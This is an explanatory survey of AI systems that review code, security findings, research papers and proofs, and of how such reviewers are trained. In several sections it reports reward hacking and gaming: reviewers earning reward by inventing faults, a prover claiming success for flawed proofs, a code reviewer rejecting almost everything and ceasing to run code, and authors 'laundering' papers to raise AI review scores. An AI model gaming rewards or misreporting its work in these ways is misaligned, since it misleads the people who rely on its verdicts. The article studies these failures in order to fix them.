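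The breakdown by stage is also rough. Removing 63 percent of 171 and then 42 percent of the rest leaves about 37, and the final count was about 36. That leaves about one rejection for the last two stages, yet Agarwal credits stage D alone with about five. The stages took shape during the project, and Agarwal assigned earlier rejections to them afterwards, so the breakdown combines searches that followed different procedures. On the two targets where the finished procedure was in use from the start, it rejected 25 of 30.

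In libfuse, a library for building file systems, the model from another family found errors in three of 19 proposed repairs that Claude agents had already approved. But it might have found them because it was a different model, because it was better at the task, or because it was one more reviewer.

### Ten reviewers and one test

Agarwal made the test in stage C compulsory after an earlier failure. Agents examining OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, reported that it was vulnerable to an attack named after the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher. The attacker sends many altered copies of an encrypted message. If the program responds differently when a copy decrypts into the right format, each response reveals a little information, and the attacker can eventually work out the message.

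All ten agents assigned to review this claim endorsed it, including a final arbiter that used a stronger model. Then another agent, with a fresh context, compiled OpenSSL and tried three cases. The responses that were supposed to differ were identical, so the attacker would learn nothing.

All the reviewers had assumed that a message in the right format yields the real key for the rest of the data. That is true of the original message, but an altered copy that happens to have the right format yields a wrong key, which fails the next check in the same way as a badly formatted copy. More reviewers with the same assumption would probably also have agreed that the flaw was real, but the test did not depend on anyone noticing the assumption.

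The opposite mistake happened with lcms2, a library that converts colours between devices. Agents had found a calculation that could produce a number too large for the space reserved for it. Every reviewer voted to reject the finding because triggering the flaw seemed to need a file of at least 174 megabytes, which an attacker could hardly get anyone to open. A person overruled them, and an agent with a different task searched other combinations of dimensions and found one that triggered the flaw with a 4.8-kilobyte file. The flaw became one of the project's four official vulnerabilities.

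The reviewers had in effect claimed that no small trigger existed, but they had not searched widely enough to support that claim. At present, a wrongly rejected flaw is recovered only if a person notices it, and a person is unlikely to reread 135 rejections. Agarwal suggests automating this step by having a fresh agent argue for any flaw that reviewers reject unanimously, but has not tested the idea.

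Agarwal concludes that unanimity should not raise confidence by itself. Two striking cases are not enough to show that in general, since nobody counted how often unanimous reviewers were right. If reviewers share only some of their errors, a unanimous vote is still some evidence, though much weaker than the same number of independent votes would be. Testing the objection often takes so little effort that the vote is unnecessary.

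Agarwal acknowledges other limits of the project. One person with expert knowledge ran it and often stepped in, and no agent found a vulnerability entirely by itself. The project also didn't include an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time to see what each contributes. We therefore can't tell whether the instructions to refute, the fresh contexts, the second model family or the tests contributed most to the results. The choice of target also mattered, since about 15 agents found two vulnerabilities in libfuse while more than 80 found none in Chrome.

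### What a test can leave open

A test can be wrong too. One of Agarwal's agents wrote a program to show that wolfSSL, another encryption library, leaked secret information. The program reported a leak, but the value it had detected was one it had calculated itself. Running the same test on a version known to be free of the flaw would expose many mistakes like this, because the test should find nothing there.

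A sound test shows only what a program does, and someone still has to decide whether that is a fault. In May 2026 curl's developers received a report produced with Mythos, a model from Anthropic, that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg, the team spent hours on them and accepted one as a vulnerability. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentions, and one was an ordinary bug. Running the code would not have ruled out those three, because curl does behave that way. The reviewer had to compare the behaviour with the documentation, which is why an objection should name the claim it refutes.

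A good test still saves the people who receive a report a lot of work. In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The report included a complete environment for reproducing the attack, and the developers confirmed the flaw within hours. Stenberg now asks all reporters for a script that triggers the flaw they report. Without one, the developers, who have the least time, have to write it themselves.

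### Anthropic's code review

Some companies now sell reviewers with a checking step built in. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a product that sends several agents to look for bugs in each proposed change. According to Anthropic's documentation, each agent looks for a different kind of problem, and a further step checks the suspected bugs against how the code behaves. The product then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining bugs and posts them beside the relevant lines. Customers can also require evidence, such as a file and line citation for any statement about behaviour. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average.

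Anthropic uses it on nearly all its own changes. 54 percent of those changes now receive substantive review comments, up from 16 percent before. Engineers mark fewer than 1 percent of its findings as incorrect. If that figure is close to the true share of false findings, the checking step works very well, and far better than most of the reviewers in the previous section.

The published figure may not be close to the reviewer's true error rate. According to the documentation, each comment has buttons for rating it as useful, or as wrong or noisy, but an engineer can ignore both. Anthropic does not say how many findings engineers rated. Suppose the reviewer is wrong 15 percent of the time, and engineers rate one finding in 20, whether it is right or wrong. They would then mark only 0.75 percent of all findings as incorrect. But engineers may be more likely to complain about a false finding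 than to praise a correct one, in which case the published figure would be nearer the true rate.

The figure cannot measure missed bugs, because engineers can only mark findings that the reviewer posted. If 100 changes contain 40 serious bugs and the reviewer reports ten of them with no false alarms, engineers will mark none of its findings as incorrect, and 30 bugs will go through. The rise from 16 to 54 percent shows that more changes receive comments, and probably that the reviewer finds bugs people used to overlook, but it doesn't show how many remain.

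A stricter checking step could improve the published figure while letting more bugs through, because it would discard doubtful findings before any engineer saw them. Some of those findings would be real bugs, like the flaw in lcms2. Anthropic could estimate how many by having people examine a random sample of the discarded findings. To estimate how many bugs no agent suspected, it could plant known bugs in some changes before review, or trace bugs that turn up later to the changes that introduced them and count how many the reviewer had missed.

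## Reviewing papers, where no test settles the matter

Reviewers can rarely check a suspected fault in a research paper by running a test, as they could with a program. Suppose the engineer at the online shop writes a paper about her index and claims in the abstract that it made search 40 percent faster on the live site. One reviewer might quote her methods section, where she writes that she timed a copy of the site. Another might recalculate the gain from her own table, where the median falls from 340 to 260 milliseconds, and get 24 percent. A third might object that one week is too short to show that the gain will last. Anyone can check the quotation and the arithmetic, but whether a week is long enough is a matter of judgement, and database experts may disagree.

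Even an objection about what a paper contains can take some work to check. *PaperDoctor* (2026) describes a feedback tool that has to quote the original sentence whenever it reports a writing mistake, so the author can find it quickly. A reviewer who says that something is missing has no sentence to quote, so someone has to search the whole paper to refute the claim. *TADDLE* (Duan and Li, 2026) gives the example of a model that criticizes a paper for not extending its method to a certain kind of problem, when the appendix has a section on that extension.

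### How far human reviewers agree

Human reviewers agree with each other only a little more often than they would by chance. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* (Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues) cites an average kappa of 0.17 for journal manuscripts. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If two reviewers each recommend half of all papers, they would agree on 50 percent by chance, and a kappa of 0.17 means they agree on about 59 percent.

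Reviewers' overall judgments also agree only weakly. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.31 between human reviewers' overall scores for the same paper at a large conference on language processing. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers independently, and each rejected about half of what the other accepted. A paper that one committee rejected had about a 15 percent chance of being accepted by the other. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, they disagree on about 24 percent of them (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.15).

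Human reviewers also miss most of the errors that researchers plant. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which reviewers for a medical journal found an average of two of the eight weaknesses inserted into a manuscript, and 16 percent found none. In later studies, reviewers caught less than a third of major inserted errors, and training helped only slightly and not for long. An automated reviewer that finds a quarter of inserted errors therefore does about as well as people did in these studies, though on different papers.

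### Finding inserted errors

Nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with a real paper, so researchers plant errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) started from papers accepted at ICML 2025, another machine-learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT 5 identified a paper's main claims and rewrote one or more passages so that one of the claims no longer held. The same model then looked for the error, and the researchers discarded any error that it found or judged too easy. Five models read the remaining 713 faulty papers and listed up to ten suspicious passages per paper, with the most serious first.

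GPT 5 did best, flagging a passage with the inserted error in 39 percent of the papers, but its top-ranked passage contained the error in only 9 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 20 percent. Part of the gap comes from the number of guesses, since GPT 5 typically returned nine passages and Gemini four. Counting only the first three passages, GPT 5 found the error in 19 percent of the papers and Gemini in 16 percent. The scoring ignores whether the other passages pointed to real faults, so it doesn't measure precision.

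In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) tested an automated reviewer that keeps a log as it reads. The log lists the paper's claims, each marked as supported, weak, invalid or not yet verified, along with open questions and notes. The final review must cite log entries for every strength or weakness. Fang and colleagues gave it 115 papers, each with one inserted logical error, and counted an error as found only if the review named it as a weakness. ProReviewer found 27 percent of the errors. The next best system found 21 percent, using a language model about 50 times larger, and two other systems found 5 percent or less.

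Some of the errors missing from ProReviewer's reviews were in its log. Two people checked 120 points from its reviews and found that the cited log entries supported 98 percent of them, but 13 percent of those entries misrepresented the paper, for example because the model had read a number from the wrong row of a table. About one point in six failed one check or the other. Anyone checking such a review has to go back to the paper, because the log may contain the same mistake as the review.

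Current models can do much better than this when the errors are easier to find. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors included typos, small changes to decimals, and percentages that add up to more than 100. Skepthical, a system the researchers built, found 71 percent of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 77 percent in the machine learning papers. GPT-5.5 alone, given detailed instructions, found 61 and 81 percent. Most of the twelve AI reviewers tested had false-positive rates below 10 percent on the original papers.

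Tools helped most where a reviewer could support an objection with a recalculation or a quoted source. In astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79 percent of the numerical errors by reading alone and 91 percent when it could write and run code. Skepthical, which always retrieves the cited papers, found 47 percent of the misrepresented citations in astrophysics, while no other reviewer found more than 27 percent. It had no lead in machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better.

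### Flaws that were already there

*PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) collected the flaws that human reviewers and five automated systems raised in 600 papers from three machine-learning conferences, without inserting any. A language model then read each paper, rejected the flaws it considered invalid, merged duplicates and labelled the rest critical or minor. The remaining flaws served as the answer key.

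| Reviewer | Critical flaws found (%) | Minor flaws found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer2 | 64 | 47 |
| DeepReview | 35 | 23 |
| Human reviewers | 31 | 25 |
| TreeReview | 25 | 32 |
| CycleReviewer | 22 | 18 |
| SEA | 20 | 21 |

Reviewer2 kept its lead when two other models acted as judge. But the human figure is for individual reviewers, and a paper normally has several. Of the flaws that people contributed to the pool, 84 percent were raised by only one of a paper's human reviewers, so a full set of human reviews would cover well over 31 percent. The judge kept nearly all of these single-reviewer flaws, which suggests that much of the disagreement between reviewers comes from noticing different things. An editor who ignored every objection that only one reviewer made would throw away most of the real ones.

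The pool also favours whoever raises the most flaws. Suppose a person finds three real flaws in a paper and a model finds six others. The person's recall is 3/9, or 33 percent, but it would be 100 percent without the model. The pool omits flaws that nobody noticed, so every reviewer's true recall is lower than the table shows.

The judge classed about 3.6 percent of the flaws Reviewer2 reported as invented, and 16.2 percent of CycleReviewer's. Phan and colleagues call these lower bounds because the judge rarely rejects a flaw. Experts assessed flaws from 30 of the papers and agreed with the judge on whether a flaw was valid 77 percent of the time, with an F1 of 0.875. If the experts rejected 23 percent of the flaws, a judge that accepted every one would score almost the same, so the true rates could be several times higher.

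### Why the figures differ

| Study | Faults to find | What the reviewer had to produce | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | One inserted error that a model had failed to find | Up to ten faulty passages | 39% |
| Fang and colleagues | One inserted logical error | A general review | 27% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | Four inserted errors per copy, from subtle to blatant | A review, with or without detailed checks | 71% |
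| Phan and colleagues | Critical flaws that some reviewer had raised | A general review | 64% |

Differences in the answer keys explain much of the spread. Xi and colleagues removed errors that a model could find, while Phan and colleagues kept only flaws that some reviewer had found. GPT 5 wrote 9,154 errors for *FLAWS*, and the researchers discarded most of them as too easy. It then searched for 1,358 that were left and found 53 percent, and the researchers discarded those too. In the final test, GPT 5 found 31 percent of its own remaining errors, all of which it had missed in the earlier search. The 39 percent score is therefore for unusually hard errors, and it doesn't mean that models miss 61 percent of the serious mistakes in ordinary papers.

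A reviewer's score also depends on what the test counts as a flaw. *PRISM* credits a review for saying that a paper lacks an important comparison, and a reviewer can often guess that this complaint will apply. To find an inserted logical error, a reviewer has to notice that one particular statement conflicts with the rest of the paper. DeepReview found 35 percent of the critical flaws in *PRISM* but only 5 percent of the errors in Fang and colleagues' test, though Fang and colleagues had retrained it on a different model, which may account for some of the difference.

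One advantage of inserted errors is that the researchers know where they are. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) adds that a reviewer can't find them by searching online. But like the artificial bugs in Mahmud's chip designs, they may be easier to spot than an author's own mistakes, since they usually contradict the unaltered text. A good score on inserted errors therefore shows mainly that a reviewer can check one part of a paper against another, which is a different skill from recognising that an experiment was badly designed from the start.

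*FLAWS* used models from 2025, and ProReviewer runs on a small model, so neither result is a good guide to what the strongest current models can do.

### Asking for a review or asking for errors

In 2023 Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah put one deliberate error into each of 13 short computer-science papers. GPT-4 did badly when they asked it to review each paper, and better when they asked it to look for errors. It found seven of the errors in at least one of several attempts. According to their paper, *ReviewerGPT?*, the six papers where it failed did not contain a complete proof of the claim, so the model would have needed outside knowledge to see the mistake. GPT-4 also sometimes faulted parts that were correct.

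Later experiments with larger samples support the finding for some models. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 conference submissions, leaving evidence against each error in the paper. Two older open models found 12 percent of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22 percent when also told to cross-check the numbers, figures and references.

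Zubeldia and colleagues compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with 978 lines of instructions for checking the paper. The table shows the share of inserted errors that each model found in the astrophysics papers.

| Model | One-sentence request (%) | Detailed instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 |

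The instructions tripled Gemini's score but barely changed GPT-5.5's, apparently because GPT-5.5 checks for errors without being asked. They also contained much more than a request for errors, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that request. It still seems sensible to ask for errors separately. A general review also has to summarise, praise, criticise and usually score the paper, and a model may leave out an error it has detected, as ProReviewer did. Asking for errors may also lead a model to invent more of them, so anyone who changes the instructions should remeasure how often sound papers are rejected.

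### When the expert's answer is wrong

Someone checking an objection that rests on a recalculation can make a mistake too, even though such objections look like the easiest to settle. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Each had a definite answer that was hard to guess, and a typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run code, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3.

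The researchers had at first marked several more of the model's answers wrong. When they looked more closely and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, the model's answer was right in each of these cases.

Someone who trusted the original key would have counted these answers against the model. Farrag found the same problem in tests of code reviewers, where many supposedly invented faults were real. How far to trust the key depends on how often each side is right. Suppose the model is right 98 percent of the time and the experts' first solutions 94 percent, and that their mistakes are independent. When the two disagree, the expert is wrong about three times in four:

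(0.06 × 0.98) / (0.06 × 0.98 + 0.94 × 0.02) = 0.76.

This leaves out the rare cases in which both are wrong. The disagreement shows the researchers where to look again, but they need a fresh calculation to find out who made the mistake. If the model and the expert make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to prompt another look.

The problems each had a single numerical answer, so the experts could recognise their errors when they went back. Chandra and colleagues also point out that choosing a worthwhile question is a separate part of physics, which their test doesn't measure. A referee also has to judge whether a paper's question is worthwhile, and no corrected calculation will settle a disagreement about that.

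### The dispute over automated peer review

Baumann, Pei and colleagues argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) that current AI systems should not write reviews of papers. They say an automated system would at least have to preserve the variety of opinion among reviewers and resist manipulation by authors, and that current systems do neither.

To measure variety, they had AI reviewers assess 60 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The average text-similarity score between reviews of the same paper was 0.88 for AI reviewers and 0.81 for humans. The AI reviewers also reused stock questions. One model used the words "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22 percent of the papers. Some similarity is fine, since every reviewer of the engineer's paper ought to object to the 40 percent. It is a more serious problem on questions of judgement,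 where an editor wants several points of view, and when all the models overlook the same error.

To test whether AI reviewers can be manipulated, Baumann and colleagues gave a language model each paper with its AI review and had it rewrite the paper without any new experiments. This "paper laundering," as they call it, cost about 25 cents a paper and raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Hatzel and colleagues object that the instructions didn't limit the model to cosmetic changes, and Baumann and colleagues concede that some edits added interpretations that the results didn't support. But rewarding unsupported interpretations is also a flaw in a reviewer. When Hatzel and colleagues ran their own version, with up to ten rounds of revision, scores rose significantly for up to 35 percent of papers, though only in some set-ups.

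Scores from human reviews also predicted the conference's decisions better than scores from AI reviews did. In comparisons of one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score was higher for the accepted paper 82 percent of the time, while the average AI score was higher for it 71 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviews helped determine the decisions. Only about a fifth of the reviews were AI-generated, so the human average usually drew on more reviews and probably had more influence on the result.

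Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that we should compare AI assistance with how peer review actually performs, and the agreement figures above suggest that human review is poor too. Baumann and colleagues answer that human errors are spread over many people and partly cancel out, whereas one model's errors affect every paper it reviews. A rewrite that gets a better review from a widely used model will work wherever that model is used, while a trick that fools one referee may not fool the next. Their answer seems right about scores and decisions, and the earlier evidence that different models share their mistakes supports it.

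This argument is much weaker against using models only to look for errors. If a model flags a passage or a calculation, a person can check it and ignore the flag if it is wrong, so a shared mistake need not affect the decision. Porsdam Mann and colleagues favour this kind of limited, supervised use. Phan and colleagues suggest that a system such as Reviewer2 could list possible flaws while people keep the final verdict. Baumann and colleagues accept automation for tasks whose results people can verify quickly, such as spotting invented references. But they object that tools for finding errors in papers have had false-positive rates as high as 35 percent, and they would let authors use these tools on their own drafts before letting the tools influence reviewers.

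The disagreement over error-finding is mostly about precision and whether busy reviewers will check what a model tells them. The AI conference AAAI 2026 gave authors an AI review alongside the human ones. Survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to make technical errors of their own and to dwell on minor points.

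Baumann and colleagues describe an experiment at NeurIPS 2026 that should provide better evidence. It randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work alone, with a model they can use as they like, or with structured help from a model. Senior reviewers then rate the reviews without knowing how they were produced. Those ratings will show which reviews look better to an experienced reader. To learn whether the help leads reviewers to catch more real errors, or to repeat more false ones, the organisers would also have to include papers whose errors they already know.

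## Training reviewers to report only real faults

Instructions and checking steps leave the model itself unchanged, but developers can also train it to review, usually by reinforcement learning. The model writes many reviews, each review receives a numerical reward, and training makes the model more likely to write reviews like those with high rewards. The simplest reward is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one.

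That reward has a loophole because a model can earn it with an invented fault. The engineer's `lowest_price` function is faulty because it mishandles a price of 0. Suppose a model says instead that it fails when the highest price comes first. The function handles that case correctly, but the model still earns the full reward because its verdict of "faulty" is right. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a reviewer of coding agents' work that is trained by reinforcement learning with the same loophole. The reward is +1 if the reviewer correctly predicts whether the work passes its tests and −1 otherwise, whatever reasons it gives.

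Models that check mathematical proofs often reach the right verdict for bad reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 888 proofs that experts had already checked and annotated. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 73 percent of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55 percent for reasons that matched the experts' notes. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on wrong or incomplete reasons.

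### Rewarding the reasons as well as the score

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to close the loophole by having a second model check the reported faults. Their paper, *DeepSeekMath-V2*, came from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

1. They collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs.
2. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound one with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0.
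3. A model called the verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score.
4. Mathematicians rated the verifier's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those ratings.
5. The verifier then trained further, with the meta-verifier's rating as part of its reward.

In step 3 the reward was R_format × R_score. The first term is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the mathematicians'. In step 5 the reward became

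R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

Suppose the mathematicians scored a proof 0 because it assumes what it sets out to prove. The table shows the verifier's reward for each of four correctly formatted analyses, if the meta-verifier follows its instructions.

| Faults reported | Score given | Reward in step 3 | Meta-verifier's rating | Reward in step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
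| Only an invented one | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The real one and an invented one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row looks odd because the meta-verifier checks only the faults that the verifier reports. It has instructions to treat a report of no faults as reasonable even if the proof has obvious errors, so only the score term penalises a missed fault. A verifier that finds one fatal fault and overlooks three others still earns 1.

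The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it. The average would also have risen if the verifier had learned to invent faults that the meta-verifier accepts. Analyses that report no faults also raise both averages, since they normally get a rating of 1. If half the analyses reported none, the average for the rest would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92. Mathematicians could settle how much of the gain is real by rating a fresh sample of analyses from before and after the training, without knowing which were which.

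Kong and colleagues provide a more independent test by comparing their verifier's verdicts with experts' verdicts on 94 proofs it had not trained on. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above, except the third, which replaces the second row's reward.

| Version of the verifier | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 |
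| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 |
| More annotated proofs, mostly invalid | 56.8 | 79.8 |
| Repaired proofs added as valid examples | 81.4 | 77.0 |
| Accept only if eight separate passes all accept | 79.4 | 85.0 |

The verifier caught slightly more invalid proofs when it was rewarded for its reasons, but the difference was at most five proofs out of 94. The choice of training examples had a larger effect on false rejections. Training mostly on invalid proofs made the verifier too ready to reject. Adding about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired using the experts' corrections more than reversed this effect.

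### A prover that has to grade itself

Shao and colleagues also used the verifier to train a prover, the model that writes the proofs. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded both parts. If the layout is right, the reward is

R = 0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z,

where R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is the reward for the self-assessment, which is the accuracy of the prover's own score multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of its reasons. The table assumes a rating of 1.

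| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover that writes a worthless proof scores 0.24 if it accurately admits the failure and nothing if it claims success. The proof has to carry more weight than the self-assessment. If the weights were swapped, the prover could score 0.76 by writing obvious nonsense and correctly calling it worthless, and so score higher than by attempting a hard proof with a 50 percent chance of success.

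If a proof can score only 0 or 1, the prover maximizes its expected reward by claiming success whenever it is more likely right than wrong, even with the right weights. The reward therefore discourages false claims of success but doesn't require the prover to be nearly certain. Because the verifier supplies the proof's score, a proof with a mistake that the verifier always overlooks gets the same reward as a correct one.

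### Labelling proofs by trying to fault them

As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder for people to find, and scoring its proofs took longer. Shao and colleagues automated the scoring for the last two rounds of training. The verifier analyses each proof many times. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks the analysis several times, and most of those checks have to confirm the fault. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets a score of 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. They say the automatic scores agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no error rate.

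A similar test was used to solve the hardest contest problems. The prover wrote 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times and revised the best. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 analyses, or after 16 rounds.

If each analysis had an independent 5 percent chance of finding a certain error, the chance that all 64 would miss it is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4 percent. Passing all 64 is therefore good evidence against errors the verifier sometimes detects, but no evidence against errors it always misses. Suppose half of all candidate proofs are flawed, and a tenth of the flawed ones contain only errors the verifier always misses. If the test rejects every other flawed proof and passes every sound one, about 9 percent of the proofs that pass are still flawed (0.05/0.55), and running more analyses wouldn't lower that figure.

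The last row of Kong and colleagues' table suggests that repeated passes share many of their errors. If the eight passes had been independent, requiring all of them to accept a proof would have caught nearly every invalid proof but accepted only 19 percent of the valid ones (0.814⁸). It actually caught 85 percent of the invalid proofs and accepted 79 percent of the valid ones, so the passes mostly repeated the same judgements. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), three ordinary verification systems likewise kept accepting some of the same invalid proofs.

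A test this strict also needs a verifier that rarely reports nonexistent faults. If each analysis had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting one, only 53 percent of sound proofs would pass all 64.

A proof can also be sound but prove the wrong theorem. *QED* (2026) reports that models writing proofs sometimes strengthened an assumption or proved only a special case, while presenting the result as the original theorem. A verifier that checks each step without comparing the result with the original theorem could pass such a proof even if it ran repeatedly.

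Mathematicians graded the DeepSeek system's best proofs for 24 problems from three competitions and judged 20 problems fully solved, including five of the six at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs for those 20 had passed all 64 analyses. For the other four, the prover had usually identified the real gaps itself. These results are encouraging, but 24 problems are too few to show how often a flawed proof passes review.

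### OpenAI's critics for code

In an earlier OpenAI project, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), people had to judge the reasons. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, describe each bug, and then rate several critiques of the altered code. They trained a reward model to predict these ratings and a critic, CriticGPT, to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Knowing where a bug was made it easier for contractors to tell a good critique from a merely confident one, and critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

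CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors who spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than they did. The two tendencies went together because a critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one.

To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

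reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised.

Suppose each passage a critique criticises adds k to its score. If one critique starts at 2.0 and criticises two passages, and another starts at 1.4 and criticises five, the first wins by 2.2 to 1.9 when k is 0.1, but loses by 2.6 to 2.9 when k is 0.3. The researchers could therefore change how many false claims they tolerated by adjusting k instead of retraining the critic, but they didn't know which value was best. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

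OpenAI later gave precision priority in the reviewer it built for Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want its comments to maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a real bug would waste an hour if missed, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is then worth posting if its chance of being right is above about 21 percent. If the bug would waste only four minutes, the comment isn't worth posting even if it is certain to be right.

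Trębacz and colleagues would use a different reviewer to train a model that writes code. They accept an over-sensitive one that misses fewer faults, because no developer has to read its false alarms during training. But they warn that a model can learn an overly cautious style to satisfy such a reviewer, so false alarms can do harm during training too.

### Paying for a counterexample

When a program can test the evidence, the reward doesn't have to depend on another model's opinion. Deng and colleagues first trained their code reviewer, Arbiter, by rewarding only correct verdicts. Arbiter could earn a high reward by rejecting nearly everything, because 85 percent of the training programs were faulty. It almost stopped running code, and its accuracy on programs outside the training set stayed between 56 and 58 percent.

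They then moved most of the reward for a correct rejection to the counterexample.

| What Arbiter does with a faulty program | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rejects it | 0.05 |
| Writes a script that runs and prints an input | 0.05 |
| The input is legal | 0.10 |
| The input breaks the program | 0.75 |
| Names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

Accepting a correct program earns 1. With the same tools, the model gave the right verdict on 71 percent of the American contest programs before this training and 87 percent afterwards. Its success rate at breaking faulty programs in both collections rose from 41 to 63 percent.

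However, the new reward encourages false acceptances. Suppose Arbiter has found no counterexample, but the program is 80 percent likely to be faulty. Accepting it earns 0.20 on average, while rejecting it with a legal but harmless input earns 0.16, assuming that rejecting a correct program earns nothing. So an acceptance may mean only that Arbiter failed to find a counterexample.

Deng and colleagues tried subtracting 0.5 for each false acceptance. On the harder problems, the share of acceptances that were right rose from 78 to 81 percent, but the share of correct programs accepted fell from 77 to 63 percent. They left the penalty out of the final version because rejecting a correct program can also be harmful.

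Models that repair code can learn to invent faults too. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) trained models on programs with a one-line bug. When the reward depended only on passing the tests, a model could earn it by fixing the bad line or by rewriting half the program. The researchers then added a reward based on precision (the share of edited lines that the repair needed) and recall (the share of bugs repaired). After that, they asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct.

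| Qwen3.5-4B | Faulty programs repaired (%) | Correct programs left alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.5 | 30.6 |
| Reward for passing the tests | 55.1 | 19.3 |
| Reward for passing, precision and recall | 55.3 | 48.0 |

Training on tests alone therefore made the model better at repairing bugs but more likely to change correct code. The richer reward countered this tendency, even though the training data contained no correct programs. The model still changed about half of the correct programs, as did GPT-5.6 Sol, perhaps because a request to fix a program implies that something is wrong with it.

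### Rewards for reviews that no test can settle

Training can't reward a reviewer of papers for breaking a program, as it can a code reviewer. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) collected 23,215 objections to 989 conference submissions, about 62 percent of them from human reviewers. GPT-5.4 judged that 45 percent of the objections rested on a wrong or uncertain premise, and that another 28 percent were sound but did not seriously threaten a main claim. It agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

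The remaining objections became the reference list for training a small model. The model's precision is the share of its objections that other models judge both sound and serious, and its recall is the share of the reference list that it covers. The reward is the F1 score of the two. Ryu and colleagues report that the trained model beat frontier models on new conference papers, and that training also improved its reviews of code and legal contracts. GPT-5.4 both labelled the training data and graded these tests, which could favour a model that had learned its preferences. However, the training still helped when a different model graded them.

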